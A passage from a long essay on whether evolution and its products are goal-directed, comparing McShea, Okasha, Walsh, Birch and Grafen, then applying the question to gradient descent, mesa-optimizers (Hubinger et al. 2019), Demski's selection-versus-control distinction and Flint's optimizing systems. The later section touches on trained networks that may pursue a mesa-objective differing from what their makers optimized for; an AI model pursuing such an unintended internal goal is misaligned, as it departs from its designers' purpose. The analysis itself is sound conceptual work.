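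His main example is the white-throated rail. More than 130,000 years ago, rails from Madagascar settled on the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators. The birds could feed and nest on the ground, so wings brought little benefit, and flying risked being blown out to sea. Their descendants lost the ability to fly, then died out when the sea rose over the island. When the island emerged again, rails from Madagascar colonised it a second time, and their descendants also became flightless.

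McShea takes this as plasticity, because the lineage followed the same path from starting points at two different times. He also sees persistence in it, because random variation must often have pushed the birds off the path to flightlessness, and they came back to it. The case is weak evidence for either property. Both colonies came from the same species and landed on the same island, so their starting points differed in date and perhaps in little else. The case therefore doesn't show that the lineage could reach flightlessness from a substantially different starting point. The evidence for persistence is weak because McShea infers both the disturbances and the recoveries, and his account of the birds' history includes no record of either.

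Convergence between distantly related lineages, such as the repeated evolution of flight and vision, is better evidence of plasticity. Biologists disagree about how much convergence dominates the history of life. Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution depends so heavily on accidents that modern vertebrates might never have appeared, while Simon Conway Morris and others replied that lineages repeatedly evolve similar solutions. McShea treats that dispute as an empirical question, but he claims that when lineages do converge because of selection, they behave as goal-directed things do.

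Even if McShea is right, the goal belongs to the lineage. The ecology of Aldabra, like the noise of the ship, has no goal. He calls natural selection a goal-directed process, but his theory supports the more exact statement that lineages under selection are goal-directed.

### What McShea concedes and what he has to count

McShea rules out any intention, spirit or consciousness behind evolution, and he also rules out inevitability. Neither mammals nor people had to evolve, since a thing can pursue a goal and fail to reach it. The goals may also be quite general. A trend toward intelligence, for example, would not determine whether the result resembles an ant or an octopus. McShea answers the complaint that he has merely renamed natural selection by saying that he meant to, because the new name shows that a lineage and a swimming bacterium have the same basic structure. He accepts that the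 marble in the bowl is goal-directed to some degree.

He does exclude some trends. A run of heads in coin tosses is directional only by chance. In a group of limbless animals, the number of limbs can only increase, but this follows from arithmetic, since no animal can have fewer than zero, and no physical field directs the change.

But McShea's account also counts much else as goal-directed. When the virus SARS-CoV-2 copies itself, its errors disproportionately put in the letter U, one of the four in its genetic code. The share of U rises until the damage is so great that selection opposes any further increase, and presumably levels off there. If it later fell, the same errors would push it back up. McShea considers this goal-directed, although the end state burdens the virus with faulty letters. The case is like that of the heaters that settle at 18 degrees because copying errors keep lowering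 their set points. He also treats the skin of a helium balloon as a field that directs the atoms inside. If someone moves the balloon ten feet north, the atoms move there too, on average, through many collisions.

For McShea, then, a goal need not be good for anything, and having one means little more than tending to end up where something large and stable pushes. He admits that his account is deflationary and that, on rare days, he sees the appeal of rejecting it for that reason. If we accept it, evolution is goal-directed, but in a sense that lacks most of what made people want to assert or deny the claim.

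The claim that only the field can direct has a more specific weakness. All the turtles in an ocean swim through the same magnetic field, yet they head for different beaches because each imprinted on the magnetic conditions at its own beach when it was young. McShea mentions the imprinting but says that the turtle's nervous system supplies none of the information about where the beach lies. That can't be quite right, because the imprint fixes where the turtle is going, while the field enables it to work out where it is. His own example of a restaurant's neon sign illustrates the same point, since drivers approach the restaurant, moths approach the sign and a coyote keeps away from both.

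A lineage has nothing like the turtle's imprint. The rails carried no record of flightlessness as a state to reach, and their inherited variation and the conditions on the island together determined where they ended up. In that respect a lineage is more like a bacterium, which climbs a gradient without storing a destination, and this is the comparison McShea prefers. Measures of persistence and plasticity cannot show whether a destination is stored, because they cover only whether a thing gets closer to an end state and by what route.

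### What behaviour leaves open

Okasha thinks Darwinism rules out goals for the process of evolution, and he is sceptical of the kind of test McShea relies on. His central objection to such tests is that a system's behaviour underdetermines its goal. A system that reliably reaches one state reaches many others at the same time, so watching it does not show which of them was its goal.

Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of certain freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, because they follow an artificial lamp if an experimenter provides one, and that the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. In a lake, steady light and fewer predators occur together, so nobody could tell by observation alone which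 one is the plankton's goal.

The same problem arises for the rails, which became safe from the wind as they became flightless, and more sharply for the desert plants Ayala describes. Cacti evolved spines in place of leaves and barrel-shaped stems that store water. Other plants stay leafless in the dry season and grow leaves after rain. Still others complete their lives in the few weeks when there is water and spend the rest of the year as seeds. Ayala offers these plants as evidence that selection is opportunistic and has no specified goal. McShea could offer them as evidence of plasticity, since they all reach the same state, not drying out, by different routes. Which interpretation fits depends on how the end state is described, because the lineages converge on survival in dry ground but not on a spiny barrel.

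Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. A lamp can test whether the goal concerns light or predators, and replacing the heaters' plant with one that prefers 25 degrees can test whether the goal is 20 degrees or whichever set point is best. But experiments can distinguish only candidates that somebody has thought of, and some of those may be impossible to tell apart.

Okasha's other objection is that no behavioural definition has met all the requirements for a good one. It would have to exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process, and make sense of goals that are never reached or don't exist. A salmon whose home stream has dried up, for example, is still trying to get there, although the stream no longer sends it any signals. McShea avoids the first requirement by counting the marble as goal-directed. The salmon is a harder case for him, because on his account the direction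 comes from a field that has to be present.

The salmon also differs from a lineage in that it may keep searching for a stream that no longer exists. If predators arrived on Aldabra and flight became useful again, nothing in the rails would keep the lineage evolving toward flightlessness. Its direction would change with the ecology, after some delay if the needed variation were scarce.

These objections do not support the majority view, because they apply to organisms as well. If persistence and plasticity are faulty tests, they also fail to show that the regulation of blood water is goal-directed. Okasha accepts this. He doubts that the processes usually listed as goal-directed have much in common, since knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help anyone understand how a salmon finds its stream. He suggests that people may group them together only because they all remind us of somebody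 pursuing an aim. Psychologists have found that humans readily see purposes from an early age, even where there are none. Okasha adds that people are often not very persistent and soon give up or want something else, yet everybody agrees that they have goals.

Okasha's proposed repair is to call a system goal-directed if an internal representation of the end state helps produce its behaviour. For example, the system might compare the representation with its actual condition and act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious. Okasha prefers this account to Mayr's idea of a program because the genome constantly responds to its surroundings, which makes it a poor match for a fixed set of instructions.

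Such representations are hard to detect from outside. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to survey the ground first. This behaviour looks planned, but experiments have shown that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, without any plan.

### Walsh's reversal

Most participants in this dispute assume that selection explains why organisms are well adapted. In 2000, the philosopher Denis Walsh reversed this explanation. He argued that organisms adapt during their own lives by developing, regulating themselves and adjusting to circumstances. In his view, these capacities explain why some organisms leave more offspring than others, and selection is the overall pattern of births and deaths. If selection tends to produce well-adapted organisms, it does so because of what individual organisms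 can do.

This fits the heaters quite well. A set point of 20 degrees helps a heater survive only because the heater uses it to control the room's temperature. So each heater's regulation of its room is part of why selection moves the mean set point toward 20.

The stones do not fit Walsh's thesis, because selection shifts their mean shade although no stone adapts to anything. Walsh could reply that stones of a suitable shade aren't adapted in any interesting sense. But then his thesis covers only populations of organisms, and in them the explanation runs in both directions. The behavior of earlier heaters determined which set points survived, and selection among those heaters explains why the present ones have the set points they do. A traditional Darwinian has no reason to deny this, since nobody ever denied that what animals do affects whether they survive.

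Walsh's view changes which level seems basic. Daly holds that organisms have goals because of selection, whereas Walsh holds that selection appears directed because organisms were already doing something directed. Neither view requires the population to have a goal of its own.

### One standard for both levels

Much of the disagreement would disappear if each side kept to a single standard. It would cost both of them something.

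| Standard | Thermostat | Swimming bacterium | Lineage under selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | Passes | Passes, to a modest degree | Passes, as long as it has inherited variation |
| An inner state that represents the end state | Passes, if a dial setting counts | Doubtful | Fails |
| A program in the strict sense | Fails | Passes only if its genome is a program | Fails |
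| Belief-like and desire-like states | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Defenders of the majority view who use persistence and plasticity as the criteria for goal-directedness must count lineages as goal-directed too. If a bacterium is goal-directed because it keeps getting nearer to food, then so is a population that keeps getting nearer to its best set point.

A defender of the view that only organisms have goals could instead say that having goals requires real beliefs and desires. That would exclude natural selection, but also most living things. Okasha takes a test for goals in this sense from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's work on animal behaviour. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is only a habit. Dickinson thinks rats can pass this test and a second test of whether they learn that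 a different action now brings the food. An insect flying toward a lamp is a standard example of behaviour that falls short. The defender would then have to say that only some animals have goals.

McShea's side has the opposite problem, because anyone who attributes goals to lineages based on their behavior must also attribute them to the letters in a virus's genome and the atoms in a balloon. Anyone who does this must also accept that calling a trend goal-directed doesn't help explain it. For example, selection already explains why some rails became flightless, and saying that they were heading for flightlessness predicts nothing more about them.

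The requirement of an inner representation is the most promising ground for the majority view. The salmon and the thermostat have such a representation and the rails' lineage doesn't, and having one doesn't require a mind. But the requirement would put some familiar examples in doubt. A tadpole growing into a frog, one of Nagel's clearest cases of a goal-directed process, would qualify only if something in the tadpole represents the frog. Okasha notes that some philosophers have defended the idea that genes represent the bodies they help to build, and that this is more controversial than the idea that brains represent the world.

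## What is maximised, the population's fitness or the organism's

Biologists often talk as if something in evolution had goals, even when they don't mean it literally. They say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from grazing animals, or that nature picked out the spiny cacti. In the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha examines when such talk helps and when it misleads. Wilson explains in a review with the same title that Okasha's answer depends on what is treated as the agent. In type 1 thinking, the agent is a product of evolution, usually an organism. In type 2 thinking, it is the process of natural selection itself, often called "Mother Nature".

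Okasha defends type 1 within limits but would drop type 2, the image of Mother Nature. Veit (2021) writes in *Agential thinking* that Okasha objects to this image because it reinforces the mistaken idea that evolution leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. In the chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, Okasha argues that selection pushes populations uphill in fitness only under particular conditions, and even then not usually by the steepest route.

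### Unity of purpose

Okasha holds that type 1 thinking requires what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness (roughly, its expected number of offspring). The idea comes from human agency, where people's actions are hard to explain by what they want if their motives conflict completely.

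Some flowering plants break the condition. Genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, stop them from making working pollen. These plants pass on their mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so the genes lose nothing when the pollen fails, and they gain if the plant makes more seeds instead. Okasha says that we can treat this male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

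Wilson doubts that the condition can serve this purpose. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason destroys unity, probably no organism qualifies, because genes that spread despite harming their carrier are too common. If some disunity is acceptable, it is unclear when a biologist has to switch from the plant to its genes, since the plant could equally be described as tolerating its mitochondria.

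Wilson is right that there is no sharp boundary, but Okasha may not need one. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, quotes Okasha as saying that an organism stops being agent-like "to the extent" that its traits work against each other, and takes him to mean that agency comes in degrees. On that reading, male sterility weakens the case for treating the plant as an agent with respect to its pollen, but barely affects the case with respect to its roots.

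### Gardner's and Veit's criticisms

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) argues that usefulness justifies a scientific concept, and that Okasha should examine how well agency helps biologists make predictions rather than how well it describes organisms. Physicists, for example, use point masses even though none exist. A biologist who speaks of the optimum for a trait must have in mind an agent and a goal that the optimum would serve, but need not believe that any real trait is at its optimum.

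Okasha agrees that the justification has to be empirical. According to Veit, he replies that frequent use doesn't prove this way of thinking is useful if people find it hard to stop. There is good reason to worry about this, since adults in a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel attributed intentions to two triangles and a circle after watching a film of them moving around a box.

Gardner and Okasha also disagree about groups of genetically identical individuals, such as the cells of a body. When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, Gardner says we can treat either the cell or the whole body as the agent. He accepts both views because they lead to the same predictions. Okasha wants to assign each trait to one level. For example, speed in a herd of deer is an adaptation of the individual deer, not of the herd, unless it has some social aspect. If prediction is all that matters, Gardner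 is right, but then there may be no single answer to which product of selection has the goal.

Veit is more sympathetic to Okasha but makes two objections. The first is to Okasha's description of agential thinking as a way of understanding traits by their contribution to fitness. Veit argues that people treated living things as agents long before Darwin, so fitness may justify this way of thinking but can't be part of its logic. Okasha could accept this with only a small change to his view, by limiting his claim to modern biologists.

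The second complaint is that Okasha warns of harm from agential thinking but gives no cases in which it misled scientists, so Veit supplies some. In a beaker of broth, some *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria mutate and start making glue, and the sticky cells form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Later mutants stop making glue but still benefit from the oxygen, and eventually the mat collapses. Biologists called these mutants cheats, which made them look like a problem for the group. But in 2014 Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups reached higher fitness with a life cycle that used the cheats than under a regime that purged them. The cheats can detach from a doomed mat and so may serve as its offspring. Veit suspects that the word "cheat" made this idea harder to think of.

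The example is good, but it counts against type 1 thinking, because the supposed agents are cells. It doesn't support Okasha's disputed view that type 2 is the more harmful of the two. Veit mentions that Hannah Rubin, a philosopher who works on evolutionary game theory, has defended type 2. The case against Mother Nature has to rest on how populations change under selection.

### Four claims about fitness

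In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a landscape in which each point is a possible mix of genes in a population and the height is the population's mean fitness. In this picture, the process of selection drives the population up the nearest hill. Behavioural ecologists, who study what animals do and why it evolved, usually treat the organisms produced by selection as the maximisers. They ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, given its options, and expect real animals to do roughly that.

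Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four claims that selection maximises fitness. They differ in whether they concern the population's mean fitness or each individual's own fitness, and in whether they concern the population's equilibrium or the direction of change before it. One of the four doesn't fit neatly on either side of Okasha's distinction. This is the claim that selection moves a population toward a state in which every individual has the best available trait. It is about a process, but it describes the end state in terms of the process's products.

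Two small models are enough to separate the claims about the mean from the claims about individuals.

### When defection spreads

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let individuals meet at random, leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and pass on their strategy unchanged. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, then

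cooperator's average payoff = 3*x*

defector's average payoff = 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*

mean payoff = 1 + 3*x* − *x*²

Defectors average 1 + *x* more than cooperators, so they always spread. With 90% cooperators, a cooperator averages 2.7 and a defector 4.6, and the mean is 2.89. The share of cooperators in the next generation is 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or 84%. The share falls below 1% after eight generations. The mean payoff, which would be 3 if everyone cooperated, falls to 1, the lowest value it can have at any mix of the two strategies. Selection alone causes this decline, because the model includes no mutation or accidents.

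Yet every defector is doing the best it can for itself, given what the others do. Among defectors, defecting earns 1 and cooperating would earn 0. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Any of these defectors would be better off among cooperators. So the individuals act as if maximising their own payoffs while the population's fitness falls.

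Mean fitness can also fall because mating reshuffles genes. Birch cites a 1964 model by the statistician Patrick Moran in which this happens even though fitness depends on two genes and not on what other individuals do. A gene that helped a parent can harm offspring that receive it in a new combination.

### When most individuals are second best

In the other model, mean fitness does rise to its maximum. A gene comes in two versions, A and a, and each individual gets one copy from each parent. Newborns with two copies of A survive with probability 0.8, those with one of each always survive, and those with two copies of a survive with probability 0.2. Sickle-cell anaemia follows this pattern where malaria is common, since one copy of the sickle-cell version protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease. (The numbers here are only illustrative.) If A makes up a share *p* of all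 copies and mating is random, then

mean fitness = 0.8*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.2(1 − *p*)²

At *p* = 0.5, mean fitness is 0.75. A copy of A has an average survival chance of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for a copy of a, so A spreads. Over the next two generations, its share rises to 0.6 and then 0.66, while mean fitness rises to 0.80 and then 0.82. Change stops at *p* = 0.8, where copies of both versions survive with probability 0.84. Mean fitness is then also 0.84, the highest value for any *p*.

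At that point 64% of newborns are AA, 32% are Aa and 4% are aa, so 68% have a genotype inferior to Aa. Selection can't make all newborns Aa, because two Aa parents produce Aa offspring only half the time. The share of newborns that are Aa fell from 50% to 32% on the way to the maximum.

| Claim | Prisoner's dilemma | Gene with two versions |
|---|---|---|
| The population rests where mean fitness is highest | False, it rests at the lowest mean | True, it rests at 0.84 |
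| Selection raises mean fitness | False, the mean falls toward 1 | True, the mean rises from 0.75 |
| The population rests where every individual has the best available trait | True, given what the others do | False, 68% do not |
| Selection moves the population toward such a state | True, defectors keep spreading | False, the best genotype becomes rarer |

In *Fitness maximization*, a shorter companion paper, Birch argues that none of the four claims implies any of the others. He adds that claims about the mean and claims about individuals often concern different timescales. Suppose a mutation produces a third version of the gene that guarantees survival whatever the other copy is. Since the average chance of survival is 0.84, this version spreads until practically everyone survives, so the earlier resting point was only temporary.

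The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein compared a population to a streetcar that makes several such temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before a final stop at a Nash equilibrium. The claim about individuals then holds in the long run, but only if the right mutation appears and conditions stay the same until it does. Birch regards whether this happens as an empirical question. The population of defectors is already at a Nash equilibrium, so the final stop can have the lowest mean fitness of all.

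### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the part of the genetic variance in fitness that comes from adding up the average effects of single genes. Since a variance can't be negative, mean fitness apparently can't fall, and the prisoner's dilemma looks like a counterexample.

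George Price explained in 1972 how the theorem could still be true. It covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that would occur if the genes' effects on fitness stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma with half the population cooperating, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3, for a mean of 2.25. In the next generation a third of the population cooperates. If payoffs had not changed, the mean would now be 2.5, an increase of 0.25. This equals the variance in fitness (0.5625) divided by the mean (2.25), which is the form the theorem takes when generations are separate. But because everyone now meets fewer cooperators, the average payoff falls to 1 for cooperators and 2.33 for defectors, and the actual mean is 1.89.

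Some theorists, including the biologist Alan Grafen, treat the increase of 0.25 as the contribution of natural selection. Birch disagrees, because selection also caused the drop in payoffs by making cooperators rarer. In this model he must be right, since selection was the only process at work. Okasha once suggested that the theorem describes what selection does in a constant environment, if the environment includes the current mix of genes. Birch answers that selection can't act in an environment that is constant in that sense, because it acts by changing the mix. Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that Fisher had a robust and simple intuition but explained it badly. One can accept the intuition that fitter variants become more common without concluding that average fitness rises.

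Gardner, by contrast, thinks the theorem is important because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximising its fitness as the agent's goal. When relatives interact, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. According to Veit, Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. The reply seems fair, because the theorem relates a change in a population's average to a variance, and deriving an individual's goal from that requires an interpretation that isn't in the equation.

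### Grafen's maximising agents

Grafen has also tried to prove the claim about individuals directly, in a programme called Formal Darwinism. He connects two pieces of mathematics. From population genetics he takes a version of an equation due to Price:

change in average score = covariance of fitness and score / mean fitness

A score is any number that offspring inherit as an average of their parents' contributions, such as the share of an individual's gene copies that are A. He takes the optimisation problem from economics. It consists of a set of available traits and a quantity to maximise, for which he uses an individual's expected fitness relative to the population's average.

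He then says there is "scope for selection" if the average of some possible score is expected to change in the next generation, and "potential for positive selection" if some available trait is spreading or would spread if it were present. His main result is that every individual has the best available trait if and only if there is neither scope nor potential. He also proves that when all individuals are equally far from the best, there is potential but no scope.

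The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair and that every individual faces the same problem. The 2002 version also excluded social interaction, which would rule out the prisoner's dilemma. Grafen allowed social interaction in 2006 by making inclusive fitness the quantity to maximise, but he did not extend the proofs to cases where a trait's fitness depends on how common it is.

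Birch objects to treating Grafen's result as a proof of the ecologists' assumption, because having neither scope nor potential for selection is not the same as being at rest. The gene with two versions illustrates the difference. At *p* = 0.8 the covariance between fitness and the share of A copies is zero, so the population stays where it is. But individuals still differ in fitness, and Grafen's definition allows for a hypothetical score that varies along with fitness, so there is still scope for selection. In a population made up entirely of Aa, every individual has the best genotype, so there is neither scope nor potential. Yet half of the next generation will be AA or aa, and mean fitness will drop from 1 to 0.75. Grafen has discussed such cases and granted that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links".

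Grafen's results also don't establish that populations tend to move toward the best traits. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, so each spreads in turn and the population may never settle. The results hold throughout this cycle. In the companion paper, Birch reads Grafen more charitably, as defining an unusual kind of equilibrium for which the claim about individuals is true. Whether real populations tend to reach such equilibria is still open.

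Birch thinks ecologists can still treat animals as maximisers. They rarely know the genes behind the behaviour they study, so they bet that the genetic details won't matter. He considers this a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, as long as nobody treats the hypotheses as knowledge before checking the genetics. When a trait turns out to be close to the best available, biologists can infer that special conditions held in its past and test for them. This approach keeps both Gardner's tool for prediction and Okasha's demand for an empirical justification.

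### Maximising and correcting

The two models support Okasha's complaint about Mother Nature. An agent that wanted high mean fitness would not have let defection spread. We could give her another goal, such as having every individual do the best it can given what the others do, but the gene with two versions rules that out, at least until the right mutation arises. If we choose a new goal for each case after seeing the outcome, we can't predict anything by calling selection an agent. Type 1 thinking also fails in the second model, because the 68% don't have the genotype that a maximising agent would choose. Okasha's preference for type 1 therefore depends on how often each kind of thinking works, which mathematics alone can't settle.

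Even an organism with the best available trait may not be goal-directed by the cybernetic criteria. The defectors in the model maximise their own payoffs only in the sense that their fixed strategy happens to suit their circumstances. Suppose conditions change so that a cooperator who meets a defector gets 2 instead of 0. Among defectors, cooperating would now earn twice as much as defecting, but every defector goes on defecting until it dies. If mutation produces some cooperators, they will spread until they make up a third of the population. The population then adjusts without any of its members adjusting, as with the stones that inherit their shade.

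The populations in both models return to their resting points after a disturbance. If something pushes the share of A up to 0.9 or down to 0.6, it moves back toward 0.8, so the population is persistent and plastic with respect to that share. But the population of defectors is just as persistent. If some cooperators are added, they disappear again, although the mean payoff is lowest without them. So a population can return to a state whether or not mean fitness is at its maximum there. Reaching an extreme value doesn't make something goal-directed, since the marble reaches the lowest point of the bowl and isn't goal-directed. As with the heaters, nothing in either population measures mean fitness, whereas a program that trains a network computes the quantity it is meant to reduce.

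## Gradient descent as a search and the trained network as its result

AI researchers have their own way of separating a selecting process from its product, and it depends on whether something computes a score.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger et al. (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its makers optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but it may not have a goal. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function, which is a formula that rates each option. The system must represent this function explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.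 Its designer did the searching, by considering various ways to close a bottle.

Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on what goes on inside it. Suppose two networks get through a maze without a wrong turn. One has memorised the turns, and the other works out a route by examining possible paths. They behave identically in that maze, but only the second is an optimizer.

When training produces a network of the second kind, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer searches for a network, and the mesa-optimizer is the network it finds, which runs its own search ("mesa" is supposed to be Greek for "below"). People write the base objective into the training program. The mesa-objective, which nobody writes, is whatever criterion the network has come to use in its search. Hubinger and colleagues warn against imagining a small agent inside the network, because "mesa-optimizer"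 refers to the whole network. They also point out that after training, the network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. McShea similarly says that natural selection doesn't direct bacteria while they swim.

### Applying the definition strictly

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a good candidate for an optimizer because it searches the space of possible weights, and the training program contains a formula for the error. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly count as optimizers methods that improve a possible solution by small local steps.

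SGD is an odd sort of search, though, because it never compares two candidates and keeps the better one. It computes the slopes at its current weights from a sample of the data and moves, even if that step raises the overall error. The update also uses only the slopes, so if a programmer has derived the formula for them by hand, the program need not compute the error at all. This is not a serious objection, because the slopes come from the objective and would change if it did. But the optimizer then has to be the whole training program, including the error formula and the data, because the update rule alone only subtracts the step size times the slope and contains no objective.

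Hubinger and colleagues also call evolution a base optimizer, with inclusive fitness as its objective and human brains as its mesa-optimizers. Evolution doesn't meet their own definition of one, because nothing in a population or its environment contains a formula for fitness. They partly concede this in a footnote, saying that they do not expect the analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny". The example has remained popular. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it to explain mesa-optimizers, but puts "optimized" in quotation marks.

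Genetic algorithms have an explicit objective, which natural selection lacks. These programs copy candidate designs with random errors and discard the worst, much as selection does with organisms, but they score each candidate using a formula that a programmer wrote, so they meet the strict definition. The self-copying heaters could meet it too if an inspector looked up each heater's set point, calculated its distance from a stored value of 20, and scrapped the heater with exactly the probability that the cold or the heat would have eliminated it before. The population's mean set point would follow the same path, but the process would now include an explicit objective. So one process can meet the strict definition while another does not, even if no test of behaviour could distinguish them.

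Most products do not meet the definition. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not, in general, search for anything, and that plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. A trained network can meet the definition, however. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes mechanistically how a network plans when playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training on suitably chosen worked examples can produce a network that searches a graph branch by branch. With *k* layers, its look-ahead is 1 + 2^(*k* − 3), which is 5 for five layers and 9 for six. Such a network meets the definition if checking for the destination counts as an objective function. The conditions under which ordinary training produces such searches are a separate question.

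### Selection and control

The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to this definition, which he thought covered only one of two things that people mean by optimization. A selection process tries out candidates, gets a score for each, and tries again, and only the candidate it ends up with matters. A control process steers a single course of events. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight, so it cannot try ten trajectories and keep the best, and every turn affects what it can do later.

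The two also differ in how we judge their success. We can judge a selection process by comparing its result with a candidate picked at random. To judge the missile, we have to imagine flights that never happened. We may also have to decide what its target was, since nothing inside a controller needs to represent its target.

The cybernetic criteria of negative feedback, persistence and plasticity describe control. They concern a system on its way to an end state, and none of them involves candidates or scores. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) makes a similar division. In feedback control, a system may calculate the difference between its present state and its goal and act to reduce it. The system in the paper's own model does not do this. It changes at random until it reaches the goal, where it stays. If something knocked it away from the goal, it would presumably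 return eventually, but on the way it would move closer no more often than expected by chance, so Lee and McShea's measure would give it a persistence of about 0.

SGD involves both selection and control. Demski classes it as selection because people care about the final network, not about how well it does halfway through training. He notes that few people would want to run SGD on a live service, where it can make performance much worse for a while before improving it. But SGD also involves control, because it repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights, using the slope of the error at each point to determine the next move. Negative feedback describes this process well. Demski allows for this, because any clever search has to decide what to try next, and he regards that decision as a control problem.

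Natural selection, despite its name, is a less clear case of selection. A commenter on Demski's post objected that it can only modify what already exists, that it has no final output, and that a variant's success depends on how selection has already changed the organisms around it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defector earns less as defectors become more common. Demski had already remarked that evolution seems to improve things as it goes along, which is more typical of control.

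The distinction matters more for products. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by fixed formulas without comparing plans, in which case it has no goal on the strict definition. Demski thinks it is a mistake to set such things aside along with bottle caps, because missiles and plants can achieve complicated results in changing conditions. A chess program combines selection and control, because it has only one game to play but considers many moves before making each one.

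A coauthor of the 2019 paper replied in the comments that they had focused on search because a system that searches should keep choosing outputs that score well even when its inputs are very different, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The coauthor had little confidence in this argument and added that a purely behavioural definition would be preferable if someone could find one, since behaviour does the damage. Showing that a trained network isn't a mesa-optimizer therefore does not show that it has no goal in the cybernetic sense, because it might steer reliably toward some state without searching.

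Some controllers are hard to classify. The designers of the robot controller in *No Plan but Everything Under Control* (2025) give it an explicit goal, expressed as a quantity to reduce. At each moment, the controller calculates several gradients, each for a different way of reducing that quantity, and acts on the steepest. It chooses among options using an explicit objective, but it doesn't make plans or score possible futures. The finished controller itself performs gradient descent, adjusting its actions instead of its weights.

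### Flint's optimizing system

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This is close to persistence and plasticity, but Flint applies it to everything involved at once instead of asking which part does the optimizing. For example, builders, bricks and a building site together form a system that tends toward a finished house, even if someone removes a wall.

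His computing example is gradient descent on a single number. The program searches for the square root of 2 by reducing (*x*² − 2)², whose slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). With a step size of 0.05, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393, approaching 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next estimate is 1.2, and the program continues from there. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone interfered with them this way.

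Some first guesses fail, although Flint says that any number will do. From −1, the program settles at −1.414. At 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate never moves. From 4, the estimate jumps to −7.2, then to about 65, and diverges. With Flint's own, smaller step size of 0.001, the program converges from 4 but not from 30. Flint's definition still holds, since Flint also says that every basin has an edge.

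The same description fits the training of a network. The system consists of the weights, the data, the update rule and the computer that runs them. The target set is the weight settings with low error, and the basin is all the settings from which training reaches them. If the weights are damaged, further training corrects them, though this takes some extra steps. *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning* (2018) proposes ways to use this to keep long training runs going on unreliable machines.

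Training is much less robust to damage to the update rule, since changing its minus sign to a plus would make the error climb. Flint uses the word "duality" for how clearly one can separate the optimizer from what it acts on. Training has high duality because the rule does the optimizing and the weights are what it acts on. Training is also easy to retarget. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" in the data will make the same rule move the weights toward different values.

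A growing tree has almost no duality, because no part of it directs the rest, though it recovers from losing its branches and even from being cut at the base. Flint rejects the idea that natural selection is the part that does the optimizing. If we sealed one tree in a large box with soil and air, it would keep growing toward its full size without any natural selection taking place in the box.

The definition applies to natural selection at another level, since a population of heaters and the plants they share their rooms with form an optimizing system. But so does a ball in a valley, like the marble in its bowl. One reviewer of the essay complained that Flint had merely redescribed what mathematicians call an attractor. The reviewer also thought that the definition left out learning, so it would cover epidemics and runaway global warming. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group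 Dovetail, accepts that attractors count but regards agents as the more interesting cases, and says that no formal definition is generally accepted yet. Flint would reply to the marble example that optimization comes in degrees. A robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system robust to many more disturbances than gravity does.

### One rule, a line and a pole

According to Flint, a network that identifies faces in images is not an optimizing system, even if SGD trained it. A simpler pair of products shows that little of this difference has to come from the training.

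Widrow and Winter, in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition* (1988), describe a device that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A rule from 1959, one of the simplest forms of SGD, compares this sum with a desired response and adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error:

new weight = old weight + (step size × error × input)

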